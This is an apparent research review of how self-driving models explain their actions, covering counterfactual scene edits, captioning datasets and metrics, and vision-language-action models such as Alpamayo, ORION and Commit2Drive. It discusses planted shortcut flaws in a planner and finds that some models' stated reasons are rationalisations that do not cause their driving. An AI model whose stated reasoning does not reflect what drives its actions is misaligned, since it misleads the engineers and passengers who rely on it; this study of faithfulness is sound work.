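The researchers used highway scenes where the real driver's path risked a collision within four seconds but the planner had chosen a safer manoeuvre. They looked for small edits to the scene descriptions that would make the planner choose the dangerous manoeuvre instead. An edit succeeded only if it changed the decision in this way, kept the description in its normal format and left it very similar to the original.

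| Language model in the planner | Scenes | DRIV-EX | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 75 | 61.3% | 58.7% |
| Mistral | 49 | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 90 | 34.4% | 30.0% |

For Llama 3, DRIV-EX leads by two scenes, and the researchers had tuned the methods on those same scenes. The closest rival, however, used about five times as much computing. An optional last step that undoes unnecessary edits raised DRIV-EX's success rates to 65.3%, 75.5% and 55.6%. When the search fails, it may have missed a small edit that would have worked.

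Stronger evidence for DRIV-EX is that it found flaws the researchers had planted. They trained one planner on descriptions that always called the vehicle a truck before a move to the right and a car before a move to the left. In the successful counterfactuals they examined, DRIV-EX changed the vehicle type in 17 of 19 cases and other entries only 8% of the time. In another planner, they planted the flaw in the last digit of the surrounding vehicles' speeds, which few people would think to check. DRIV-EX changed those digits 53% of the time and other entries 5% of the time.

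Cardiel and colleagues then looked for flaws that nobody had planted. More than half of the edits that made the Llama 3 planner move the car to the right and into a collision had changed the car's sideways speed. They call this a shortcut, because the planner put a cue about lane changes ahead of safety. A car that is already drifting right is probably changing lanes, and the planner learned from records of what drivers did, so it may have learned to recognise a lane change in progress rather than to judge whether one is safe.

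Retraining without the shortcut made little difference. When the researchers left out sideways speed and acceleration, collisions on about 24,000 test scenes fell only from 753 to 736. Leaving out all speeds and accelerations reduced them to 631 but roughly doubled the error in how far forward the planner expected the car to travel.

Some of the edited scenes may also be impossible. DRIV-EX doesn't appear to be able to edit the car's past positions, so an edited description could have the car moving sharply sideways after two seconds of driving straight. The researchers check that each number is within a normal range, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a physically plausible scene.

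DRIV-EX needs access to the planner's internal values and is intended for engineers checking a model offline. A passenger given one of its results might be told that the car would have moved right had it already been drifting that way. This could be true of the planner without being the main reason the car stayed in its lane, since other edits might also have changed the decision. DRIV-EX also can't insert or delete text, so it can't test what the planner would have done if a particular vehicle had been absent, or if the description had included a vehicle it left out.

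## How does a system turn driving video into a stated reason?

Heat maps and edited images can show an engineer what influenced a driving network, but a passenger usually wants a sentence. Researchers typically train a text network to write one, using driving videos that people have captioned. The network soon learns to write a fluent reason for almost any clip, but connecting that reason to whatever made the car act is much harder.

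### Tying the words to the controller

In 2018, Kim and colleagues made what they believed was the first attempt to explain in words the actions of a network that drives from video. The first of their system's two parts is a controller, which takes the latest four frames from a dashboard camera, along with measurements such as the car's speed, and predicts the car's acceleration and change of direction. The controller divides the image into 240 regions and weights them with an attention map.

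A text network then takes information from the same frames, as well as the acceleration and change of direction that the controller predicted. It writes what the car is doing and why, as in "The car slows down because the light is red." The researchers trained the controller first and left it unchanged while they trained the text network, so the text has no effect on the driving.

They tried two ways of tying the text to the controller. One is to share the controller's attention map, so that the text network receives only the image information that the controller passes on. The other is to give the text network its own map and add a penalty during training if it differs from the controller's:

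penalty = λ Σₜ Σᵢ αₜᵢ (log αₜᵢ − log βₜᵢ)

Here αₜᵢ is the controller's weight for region i at time t, βₜᵢ is the text network's weight for the same region, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum over regions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two maps are identical, and large when the text network gives almost no weight to a region that the controller weights heavily.

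Suppose the controller gives 0.7 of its attention to a van parked at a crosswalk, 0.2 to a woman stepping out from behind it, and 0.1 to everything else. If the text network gives 0.1 to the van and 0.8 to the woman, the divergence is about 1.08. If it gives 0.6 to the van and 0.3 to the woman, the divergence is about 0.03. Training therefore pushes the text network's attention toward the same regions as the controller's.

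But the penalty applies only to the maps, and a separate part of the training rewards the text network for reproducing the annotators' words. If annotators usually mentioned a pedestrian in clips like this one, the text network could attend mostly to the van, as the controller does, and still write "because a pedestrian is crossing". Kim and colleagues also left it to future work to filter out regions that get high attention but don't affect the driving.

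### Did the tie improve the explanations?

For comparison, the researchers trained a version with no tie between the maps, which they called a rationalisation. It was still partly connected to the controller, since it used the same image features and received the predicted acceleration and change of direction. They scored each version's reasons with CIDEr, which measures overlap with the annotators' wording. They also had people judge the reasons for 250 clips, with three judges for each, and counted a reason as correct if at least two accepted it.

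| Version | CIDEr | Reasons judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| No tie (rationalisation) | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Shared map | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Separate maps with a penalty | 69.5 | 66.0% |

The version with a penalty did best on both measures, but in the human ratings it beat the rationalisation by only five clips out of 250, which could easily be chance. The version with a shared map did slightly worse than the rationalisation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where a stop sign could be but isn't, which might confuse the text network.

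The CIDEr scores make the tie look more helpful than it was. Both tied versions in the table used a controller trained to concentrate its attention on fewer regions, but the rationalisation version did not. Without that extra training, the shared-map version scored 62.2 and the penalty version 64.2, so much of the improvement came from the more concentrated maps. The extra training also raised the controller's average error in predicting acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared.

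There is some sign, from a single clip, that the tie can work as intended. The controller's attention was on the vehicle ahead, and the tied versions gave reasons such as "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the rationalisation's reason was that the car was turning right. However, the researchers did not remove the vehicle to check whether the controller's prediction would change.

### Whose reasons are in the dataset?

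To train and test the text network, Kim and colleagues created BDD-X, the collection of onlookers' explanations that Zadeh and colleagues later analysed. It contains 6,984 videos covering over 77 hours of driving and about 26,000 annotated actions. Kim and colleagues recruited annotators who knew US driving rules through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The annotators marked when each action started and ended. Then, writing as if they were driving instructors, they entered what the driver did in one box and why in another.

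Kim and colleagues concede that these reference explanations are themselves rationalisations. They argue that they are reasonable guesses, since a "turn right" sign explains a right turn even if nobody knows exactly what the driver was thinking. They also say it is currently impossible to obtain human explanations of what the controller was "thinking".

The reference answer for a clip is thus an observer's guess about why a human driver acted, while the system is supposed to explain why a neural network acted. Suppose the driver slowed for the woman at the crosswalk and the annotator correctly wrote "because a pedestrian is crossing". If the controller would have slowed because of the van, the faithful explanation is "because a van is blocking the view". That explanation would get a low score because it doesn't match the annotation, and training would make the text network less likely to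 produce it.

Scores against these references therefore cannot measure whether the text network gives the controller's reasons. Kim and colleagues appropriately conclude from their scores only that tying explanations to the controller makes them more plausible to people.

A text network can also do fairly well on BDD-X by learning which reasons are common. The word "light" appears 6,116 times in the dataset's reasons and "red" 3,979 times, compared with 649 for "pedestrian". If a car is stopping, a red light is therefore a good guess even without the video.

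The researchers' check on their annotators shows how well such guesses can score. Two people annotated each of 998 videos, and in 165 clips both described the action in identical words. The CIDEr score between their reasons for these clips was 200.7. When the researchers replaced one of the reasons with a reason from a different video showing the same action, the score was still 136.7, about two-thirds as high.

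### How a false reason can score well

Most researchers score driving explanations by how many words and phrases they share with a reference. BLEU-4, one of the most common measures, calculates the proportion of the explanation's single words that also appear in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If these proportions are p₁ to p₄ and the explanation is at least as long as the reference, then

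BLEU-4 = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose a car stops at a red light and the reference is "because the light is red". Here are the results for a false explanation and a true one:

| Explanation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU-4, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| because the light is green | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 67 |
| because the signal is red | 4/5 | 2/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0 |

The false explanation scores 67 and the true one scores 0. Researchers usually combine the counts for a whole test set, so a single zero has little effect on the overall score, but the false explanation still adds more to the total than the true one.

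CIDEr gives less weight to words and sequences that are common in the references. This helps when the important word is rare, but a harmless synonym can be rare too. CIDEr compares the two sentences separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, then averages the results. It is usually reported on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Using word counts from BDD-X as a rough guide, and ignoring words such as "because" and "the", I estimate a single-word similarity of about 0.30 for the false explanation and at most 0.34 for the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The true explanation loses this small lead when longer sequences are included, because it shares no three- or four-word sequence with the reference.

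Some newer measures compare meanings instead of exact words. *CommandLM* (2026), a system that captions a car's behaviour, reports BERTScore, which compares the numerical representations that a language model assigns to words. This should treat "signal" and "light" as similar, but it may not penalise the wrong colour much. "Red" and "green" appear in very similar sentences, so their representations are probably also close. A person also checks whether the action in each caption is possible given the road layout and traffic rules, which is useful but doesn't test the stated reason.

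### Judge models and driving questions

*LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) scores answers with a judge model instead of word overlap. Its dataset, from the British self-driving company Wayve, has about 28,000 short scenarios and 419,900 question-answer pairs. The questions cover what the car is doing and why, what is in the scene, and what deserves attention. The test set has 500 questions, each with two human-written answers.

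The judge, called Lingo-Judge, is a small language model trained on answers that people had marked as correct or incorrect. Given the question and a human answer, it estimates the probability that the system's answer is correct. It does this with each of the two human answers and keeps the higher estimate. It should accept "the signal is red" and reject "the light is green". On answers held back from training, its verdicts matched people's 95% of the time.

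The researchers also had people rate the answers of 17 models, and compared each model's average rating with its automatic scores. The rank correlation was 0.95 for Lingo-Judge, 0.85 for CIDEr and 0.84 for BLEU. CIDEr and BLEU measure word overlap, so word overlap was a tolerable way to rank whole systems, though it can be badly wrong about a single sentence. GPT-4V, then a leading model, answered 59.6% of the questions truthfully, compared with 96.6% for people. Later work still uses the test, including *V3LMA* (2025), a driving model that adds 3D information to a language model.

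Lingo-Judge can accept a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, but it doesn't test whether a stated reason is the system's own. It has no access to the video or to the inside of any driving system, so it can only compare an answer with human-written answers. The attention questions are about what a driver should pay attention to in the scene, so a system can answer "the cyclist on the left" and get full marks even if the cyclist has no effect on its driving.

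Many of the reasons in the training data are closer to justifications than to causes. Wayve's driving operators labelled events with short notes, such as "following lane, pedestrian on a zebra crossing, should stop". The researchers then used GPT-3.5 to turn these notes into questions and answers. "Should stop" describes the right action, but a particular driver or network may have stopped for a different reason.

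### Sharing more of the network

In *ADAPT* (2023), Jin, Liu and colleagues linked text and control more closely than Kim and colleagues had. Their system has a single video encoder, which turns 32 frames into features. One branch uses these features to write the action and the reason, and another uses them to predict the car's speed and course. The researchers trained the whole system at once on the sum of the two branches' errors, so the encoder had to learn features useful for both.

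ADAPT's control branch, which learns to measure the car's motion, improved the system's stated reasons. Their CIDEr score was 102.6 with the branch and 89.7 without it. One likely explanation is that learning to measure motion helps the system guess what an annotator would write, since a car that is slowing down is more likely to be approaching a red light.

However, the text branch could rely on the shared features of a traffic light while the control branch relies on those of the car in front, so the stated reason may not match what determined the predicted speed and course. Either branch can run without the other, so deleting the text branch would leave those predictions unchanged. The control branch predicts the speed and course for the frames it has just received, which is closer to measuring how the car moved than to choosing what it should do next.

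Human judges accepted 90.3% of ADAPT's reasons, and the paper compares this with the 66.0% that Kim and colleagues reported. But the judges of ADAPT's reasons also saw a correct description of the action, while the earlier judges saw only the reason. When judges saw ADAPT's own description and reason together, they accepted 82.7%.

### Borrowing reasons from similar clips

*RAG-Driver* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model examples to follow. For each new clip, it finds the two most similar clips in the BDD-X training set. The model receives these clips with their human annotations, then describes the action in the new clip, gives a reason for it and predicts the car's next speed and course.

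The program learned to judge similarity from training clips, which counted as similar if annotators had described them in similar words. In an example from the paper, the retrieved clip and the new one both have the reason "Because traffic has stopped in front", so the model could answer correctly by copying.

| System | BLEU-4 for reasons | CIDEr for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, with a penalty | 7.3 | 69.5 |
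| ADAPT | 11.4 | 102.6 |
| RAG-Driver without retrieval | 5.9 | 58.9 |
| RAG-Driver, clips chosen by appearance | 7.7 | 83.1 |
| RAG-Driver, full version | 11.1 | 109.1 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the examples help the model to reason. They may be right, and the full version also predicted speed and course better than ADAPT. But the examples also show the model how BDD-X annotators phrase things, and matching that phrasing directly raises the scores. RAG-Driver's score of 109.1 is higher than the 97.5 that Kim and colleagues found when comparing two people's explanations of the same actions. The two figures come from different videos, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the model seems unlikely to understand the driver's reasons better than a second person would.

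RAG-Driver did much worse on video from London with commentary by a professional driving instructor. Its CIDEr score for reasons fell to 17.1, still about twice ADAPT's 8.6. The test had only 58 questions and answers. Both the streets and the person describing them had changed, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the fall came from misunderstanding the scene and how much from unfamiliar phrasing.

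### Explainers of 2025 and 2026

Recent BDD-X results need careful reading. *Multimodal Framework for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Zarghani, Ebrahimi and Malekesfandiari, 2025) reports a BLEU-4 score of 0.72, or 72 on the scale used above, which is over six times ADAPT's. But its system receives a written description of each scene as well as the video, and the paper's example description, "Slow down due to pedestrian crossing", already contains the reason the system is supposed to work out. The system still scored 60 without any video.

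Mallick, Geiger and Kelava (2026) offer a more informative comparison in *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning*, which is based on a 2024 master's thesis. They trained a fairly small video-captioning model on BDD-X, which raised its CIDEr score from 3.9 to 105.9. Video-LLaVA, a larger general-purpose model that they did not train on BDD-X, scored 1.6 when they asked what the car did and why. It scored 8.2 when they asked for one sentence in the form "The car takes (action) because (reasoning)", with details of the road and signals.

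The new prompt did not change what the model had learned about driving, so at least part of the low score came from the form of its answers. Video-LLaVA may also have misunderstood many of the clips, and we can't tell from these scores how much each problem contributed. Mallick and colleagues noticed that their own model learned the most frequent outputs first and added detail only late in training. A system can therefore look competent when it has learned little more than the usual reasons for stopping.

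### Commentary from the driver's seat

For LINGO-1, Wayve used commentary from expert drivers in the UK, who explained their actions aloud as they drove and followed a set protocol to keep the commentary uniform (Freethink, *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they’re thinking*). A driver might say that she was slowing down because a car was merging into her lane. Her account could be incomplete, but unlike a BDD-X annotator, she was explaining her own decision.

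Wayve introduced LINGO-1 in a 2023 press release, *Robot car talk*, which says people can ask the model which factors affected its driving decisions. The release also calls LINGO-1 an "open-loop driving commentator", meaning its output did not control the car. According to the technology news site The Decoder, LINGO-1 was about 60% as accurate as human drivers. It had learned only from UK driving and could give wrong answers. The Decoder listed building it into the car's control system among the remaining technical challenges.

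Better data therefore did not solve the original problem, because the drivers' reasons need not match what determines the network's actions. Wayve's next model, LINGO-2, drives the car as well as producing the commentary. Mallick and colleagues cite the company's description of it as the first closed-loop vision-language-action model tested on public roads.

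## How do driving models that reason in words before acting work?

Wayve's LINGO-1 commented on driving that it had no part in. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that reasons in words instead writes what it is going to do and why, then produces a trajectory with those words available to it. The stated reason comes first, so it could have influenced the action.

Let x be the scene (the camera images, the car's recent motion and any route instruction), c the text and a the action. The model draws

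c ~ p(c | x), then a ~ p(a | c, x)

The second step depends on the scene x as well as the words c, so a model could learn to choose actions from the scene alone, in which case p(a | c, x) = p(a | x). Suppose a model at a crosswalk writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and brakes with probability 0.95. If someone replaced the sentence with "keep speed, the road is clear" and the probability fell to 0.10, the text would be controlling whether the car brakes. If the probability fell only to 0.94, the text would have almost no effect on braking.

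Designers can't simply remove the images from the step that produces the trajectory, because a sentence doesn't specify exactly where the kerb is or how sharply the road bends.

### How the text reaches the action

AutoVLA, a model from 2025, generates its reasoning and its actions in one stream. According to *GRAVA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model represents trajectories with an "action codebook", a fixed list of movements, each with its own code. The language model can then produce the next movement the same way it produces the next word. AutoVLA learned first from examples, then by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and gets a score for each. The second stage raised its score on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark based on real driving scenes, from 80.5 to 89.1 out of 100.

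When text and images are in a single stream, the network can use either as easily to choose a movement. A researcher can also edit the text and see which movements follow. But the design doesn't force the network to rely on the text, so the stated reason could be the real one or could have no effect on the movement.

In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, a language model writes a short statement of the decision and its cause, and a smaller network called the action expert generates the trajectory. The action expert works from the language model's internal states rather than the text itself. In *Alpamayo-R1*, it starts with 64 random pairs of acceleration and curvature values and refines them in a few steps into a drivable path.

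As in Alpamayo 1.5, these include the states for the images, so information about the scene can reach the trajectory without passing through the sentence. The text states can also contain more than the words express, because the language model computed them using the images too. The state for the word "pedestrian" might include how far away she is, or even that a van is next to her. We should therefore expect the trajectory to be related to the words, but not necessarily to follow from them.

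ORION, also from 2025, passes information through a narrower channel. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) describes it as linking a language model to a separate planner through a single planning token. This token is one item in the model's output, and the planner acts on its internal state, which is a list of numbers. That state can reflect the model's answers to questions about the scene, but also things in the images that the answers never mentioned. If the model answered "a pedestrian is crossing" while the token mostly encoded a van, the planner would slow for the van. Because the answers and the plan have a common source, they are likely to agree even if the answers did not cause the plan.

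### Labelling causes without hindsight

NVIDIA calls the sentences that it used to train Alpamayo a "chain of causation". Each links one decision to the factors behind it. For the sentences that people wrote, the procedure was:

1. Software selects 20-second clips in which the car makes a clear decision, such as stopping for the vehicle ahead. In most cases, the decision point is set about half a second before the car starts to respond.
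2. An annotator looks at only the two seconds before that point and lists the factors that might matter.
3. The annotator then sees the next six seconds and discards the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe. Otherwise, they pick the car's first decision from a fixed list of seven for speed and eight for steering, with at most one of each.
4. They write a sentence that explains the decision using the factors from step 2, along with the route or traffic rules where these apply.

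Hiding the later video from annotators prevents them from explaining an action by something that happened after it. Suppose a car slows for a bend, and three seconds later a cyclist swerves into the road. An annotator who had seen the whole clip might say the car slowed for the cyclist.

The annotators' checklist also includes a rule to prefer the immediate cause. If a car is third in a queue at a red light, they should record that it stopped for the vehicle in front, not for the light. The rule is sensible, but a network trained on such clips may still respond to the light.

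NVIDIA planned for people to check only about a tenth of the data. For the rest, it used models such as GPT-5, which also had to choose the factors from the first two seconds. The dataset used in the paper has 700,000 video segments. On 2,000 evaluation samples, these structured explanations scored more than twice as high for cause and effect as free-form ones. GPT-5 also did the scoring, so the result calls for caution, though its verdicts matched people's 92% of the time.

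The labels are better than BDD-X's in these respects, but they are still an observer's reasons, not the network's.

### Rewarding agreement between words and trajectory

*Alpamayo-R1* warns that a model trained only on these sentences may cite factors that aren't in the scene, or act differently from what it wrote. In one example, the model wrote that the car would stop at a stop sign and then continue, but the trajectory stopped halfway and never resumed.

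NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning. The model produces several pairs of text and trajectory for the same scene, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. The score has three parts:

- **Reasoning:** A large language model grades the text from 0 to 5 for how well it matches the labelled explanation.
- **Agreement:** A program converts the trajectory into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and works out from the text what the car intended to do. The pair gets 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.
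- **Driving:** The trajectory loses points for collisions, jerky motion and distance from the recorded path.

The researchers tested these rewards on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters.

| Training | Reasoning grade, out of 5 | Agreement, out of 1 | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
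| With reasoning and agreement rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the text made the explanations much better, but they matched the trajectory less well. A company that judged its model only by the quality of its explanations would have missed this decline. Rewarding agreement between the explanation and the trajectory corrected the problem, and the trajectories improved too.

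However, the agreement reward checks only the stated action, not the stated cause. If the model writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and the trajectory slows, it gets the full reward even if the van caused the slowing. The reasoning reward doesn't help, because it compares the text with a label that also contains "pedestrian". Agreement could also rise because the model has learned to write text that predicts the trajectory, even if the text has no more influence on the trajectory than before.

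During training, the language model also writes trajectories as codes, much as AutoVLA does. According to the paper, these codes let reinforcement learning adjust the words and the movements together. But when the car drives, the action expert generates the trajectory instead, so any agreement between words and movements learned through the codes has to carry over to the action expert.

The model also drove better than one trained on trajectories alone. On difficult scenes, the best of its six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the recorded one, compared with 0.99 metres for the other model. It left the road in 11% of 75 simulated scenes, compared with 17%. Training on reasons can improve driving even when the car doesn't use them, as it did for the network that Xu and colleagues built, so these results don't show that this car was using its reasons.

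### The latest Alpamayo

NVIDIA has since renamed Alpamayo-R1 as Alpamayo 1 and released version 1.5 in March 2026. The model card for *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), released in August, describes a language model with 32 billion parameters and an action expert with 2.3 billion. The training data includes about 3.7 million chain-of-causation explanations. The model can now give its decision a short label, such as "yield", and draw boxes around the objects it mentions when it answers questions about a scene.

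The basic design has not changed. In a tutorial for developers, NVIDIA says the action expert converts the model's "internal representation" into a trajectory. It also says the explanations give insight into why the model made a decision and can help show whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. That would be true if the trajectory depended on the explanation, which the design allows but doesn't ensure.

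The larger model scored 0.433 on NVIDIA's reasoning benchmark, compared with 0.414 for version 1.5 and 0.502 for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model. Its path error on difficult scenes was 0.911 metres, almost the same as version 1.5's 0.916, but it scored higher on LingoQA, with 79.2% against 74.2%. GPT-5.5 had the best reasoning score without driving the car, so this benchmark, like LingoQA, doesn't test whether the stated reasons are the ones the car acted on.

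NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super to train smaller models for vehicles and to evaluate what they do. NVIDIA doesn't expect the large model itself to run in cars. If a small model drives the car and the large one explains the trip afterwards, the explanation is a rationalisation, however well the large model reasons. The same is true when the large model labels new training data, because by default it receives the path that the recorded car went on to take and writes a reason to fit that path.

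### Adding boxes and distances to the reasoning

Liu and colleagues built GRAVA to tie the reasoning to objects that someone can check. Whenever the text introduces a relevant object, it includes a box marking the object's position in the image and physical details such as distance and speed. In one example, a vehicle is stopped 15 metres ahead in the car's lane and another is in the lane to the right. The text describes how each vehicle limits the car and ends with the decision to stay in the lane and slow down.

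The same network then writes a short command that specifies one of four kinds of motion (stop, crawl, curve or cruise) and numbers such as the final speed. A fixed formula turns the command into a path. GRAVA therefore has no separate trajectory generator that could use the images again, although the network that writes the command still has access to them.

A labelling system made the training examples by working back from the recorded path to the objects that would explain it. Reinforcement learning then scored only the path that resulted from each piece of reasoning, and adjusted the words and the command together. If the text named the wrong vehicle but the path was good, training would still make that text more likely.

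The researchers tested different kinds of reasoning on their own benchmark of difficult scenes, such as blocked roads. "Compliance" measures whether the car correctly passed an obstacle or waited behind it.

| What the model writes before the command | Compliance, out of 100 | Driving score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.4 | 74.8 |
| Coarse reasoning | 80.6 | 77.9 |
| Objects with boxes and physical details | 87.9 | 85.5 |
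| Objects, their effects on the car, and decisions | 92.3 | 90.1 |

These improvements are large, but they come from a private benchmark with a scoring formula the researchers designed. On the public NAVSIM benchmark, GRAVA scored 90.5, while the two closest models of the same type each scored 90.3.

Liu and colleagues also kept the scene fixed and replaced reasoning that had led to a poor path with reasoning that had led to a good one. The paths' average score rose from 0.44 to 0.82 out of 1, so the command does depend on the text. But it may not depend on the boxes and distances. The reasoning ends with a decision, such as "keep the lane and slow down", and the network could be using only that. Changing only "15 metres" to "50 metres" would test whether the stated distance affects the command.

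The boxes make mistakes easier to find because a reviewer can see which object GRAVA picked. When asked to identify the critical objects in a scene, GRAVA averaged 5.7 out of 10, compared with 1.3 for the model it was built from. It evidently still picks the wrong object fairly often.

### Making the decision a commitment

Zhang and colleagues start from MindDrive, a model that uses words to choose among several candidate trajectories. In one simulated scene, its text output described maintaining a slow or moderate speed, but its planned trajectory had the car accelerate, and the car hit a pedestrian. The candidates were often nearly identical, so the choice among them hardly mattered.

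The model Commit2Drive outputs one of four speed decisions in words (stop, slow, keep speed or accelerate) with a target, such as the speed to reach. A fixed rule can classify any trajectory as one of the same four decisions. For example, a trajectory counts as slowing if the speed drops by more than 1 metre per second but the car doesn't stop. Researchers can therefore check whether each planned trajectory matches the decision the model put into words.

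The more important change is in the training data. In ordinary recordings, each scene comes with one decision and one trajectory, so a planner can learn the right trajectory from the scene and ignore the decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a program to create alternatives. If the recorded driver slowed, the program also made versions in which the car stopped, kept its speed or accelerated along the same path, then removed those that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. The same images were now paired with several trajectories, and the planner could determine which one to produce only from the stated decision.

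The researchers measured how often the words contradicted the planned trajectory and how often they contradicted the car's actual motion in a simulator. SimLingo is another vision-language-action (VLA) model for driving.

| Model | Words contradict the plan | Words contradict the motion |
|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 83.5% | 69.6% |
| SimLingo | 49.3% | 21.0% |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% |

Commit2Drive's figures come from only ten routes, so the comparison is rough. But the researchers also forced it to use a different decision, and its planned trajectory followed the new decision in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. Without the invented alternatives, contradictions between words and plan rose from 2% to 25%. Both results suggest that the stated decision controls the plan.

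The last column is less encouraging. The car makes a new plan at every step, so it may follow only the start of each one. If it announced each decision to a passenger as it made it, its movement over the next few seconds would contradict the announcement about half the time. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

Commit2Drive also commits the car to a decision but not to a reason for it, so the planner receives something like "slow to 10 miles an hour" without "because a pedestrian is crossing". The model turns what it detects into short statements, which can rule out some decisions. For example, a red light within reach rules out keeping speed and accelerating. A neural network still chooses between stopping and slowing, and the commitment doesn't show why it made that choice.

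The tighter link did not make the driving worse. Commit2Drive's driving score was 78.5 out of 100, and MindDrive's was 73.2 when the researchers ran it on the same computer. MindDrive's published score is 78.0, so the improvement may be small.

### Robots, and the time it takes to write

*Reasoning-VLA* (2025) points out that robots that handle objects increasingly use the same kinds of model. Alpamayo's action expert is modelled on one for robots, π0.5-KI, which also combines movement codes in training with a separate generator for smooth motion. If a robot arm writes "the lid is in the way, so I'll lift it first" and its movement generator also has access to the camera images, the generator can produce the movement from the images without using the sentence, as it can in a car. Both kinds of model can also describe objects that aren't there in their reasoning, as the model in *R³* did.

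Writing out reasoning takes time, which matters more for a car in traffic than for a robot arm that can safely pause. On NVIDIA's test computer, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to go from images to a trajectory, just within the 100 milliseconds that the paper gives as a typical limit. Writing 40 tokens (words or parts of words) took 70 of those milliseconds. A version that wrote no reasoning took 29 milliseconds in total. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels almost a metre in 70 milliseconds.

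This partly explains why Alpamayo has a separate action expert. When the language model also wrote the trajectory as codes, the total rose to 312 milliseconds. A design in which the trajectory generator works from internal states is faster, although a single stream would be easier to test. GRAVA's short commands are one compromise. Generating text is not always the main source of delay. In Commit2Drive, perception took about 190 of 260 milliseconds, while stating the decision took only 36.

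Researchers have tried several ways to save time. *RT-VLA* (2026) trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, while *Reasoning-VLA* generates the whole trajectory in one step instead of point by point. *AutoMoT* (2026) lets reasoning and action run at different rates, so the car doesn't have to finish new reasoning before every action. Its latest text may then describe the street as it was a moment earlier, for example before a pedestrian stepped out.

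AutoVLA can also skip the reasoning when it classifies a scene as simple. This saves time where an explanation seems least necessary, but the model may misclassify a scene. If it fails to detect a pedestrian and therefore writes nothing, investigators will have no stated reason to examine after a crash.

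## Does the stated reason determine what the car does?

When a driving model writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and then brakes, its reason fits its action. Whether the reason produced the action is harder to establish, and researchers have approached it by asking three different things:

- Does the text match the action? The model writes "slow down", and its planned trajectory slows.
- Does changing the text change the action? Someone edits the sentence, leaves the images alone, and checks whether the car still brakes.
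- Does changing the scene change both? Someone erases the pedestrian from the images and checks whether the model stops mentioning her and whether the car drives on.

Agreement between text and action is the easiest of these to measure, but it is weak evidence that the text influences the action. A model's text and trajectory can match because both come from the same images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason before they act, warns that in some designs the text may only explain the action after the fact. It calls for tests that change the text and check how the action responds, and adds that changing irrelevant words should not affect the action.

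### High agreement, no dependence on meaning

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, measured agreement and then edited the text. The researchers tested ORION, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA driving simulator. Each test road had one thing to respond to, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a traffic light.

To measure agreement, Nguyen and colleagues sorted each text and each movement into accelerating, holding speed or slowing. Unclear cases could have two labels, and a text matched a movement if they shared a label. ORION's agreement ranged from 74% to 100%, depending on the scenario and the distance to the obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% as it approached a car stopped in its lane. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such falls to timing, because the car slows early and is already crawling while the text still says to slow down.

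Someone choosing a model by how well its words match its driving would therefore choose ORION. But replacing the text gave a very different result. ORION writes a description of the scene, a list of important objects and a driving decision before it plans a path. The researchers replaced this text with their own and kept the images the same. To check the method, they also fed each model its own text back in, which left its planned path unchanged.

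On an empty city street, they inserted text that ORION had written while braking. This shortened the path planned for the next three seconds at 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. With the words shuffled into nonsense, the path shortened at 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 metres. These figures come from a single run. Over nine runs, the original text shortened the path at 67.9% of steps and the shuffled text at 68.5%. On a suburban street, the shuffled text shortened the path less often than the original, at 48.1% of steps compared with 55.5%.

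The original text shortened ORION's planned path, even though it described the road as clear and recommended keeping speed, mentioning only a car in the distance. Texts that called for a stop because of a pedestrian, an animal or a red light made the path about 0.2 metres longer. With the pedestrian text in place for a whole drive, ORION averaged 18 miles an hour instead of 14. The word "depicts" appeared in all of ORION's texts on the city street. Replacing the whole text with repetitions of "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 metres, nearly twice as much as the original text did.

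ORION's text affects its path, but not through what the words mean. If ORION outputs "slow down for the pedestrian" and the car slows, the images most likely caused both the text and the slowing, so an engineer who corrected a mistake in the text would have no reason to expect better driving.

### A false obstacle in the text

Alpamayo 1.5's driving matched its own text less, but it did change with the text's meaning. On the same empty city street, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning at every step with "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane." After 5.9 seconds, the car was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0), about a third of the length of the route. A similar sentence about a pedestrian left it 14.9 metres behind.

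The false car shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by only 0.39 metres on average. But the model replanned at every step, and each new plan started from an already reduced speed, so the differences added up.

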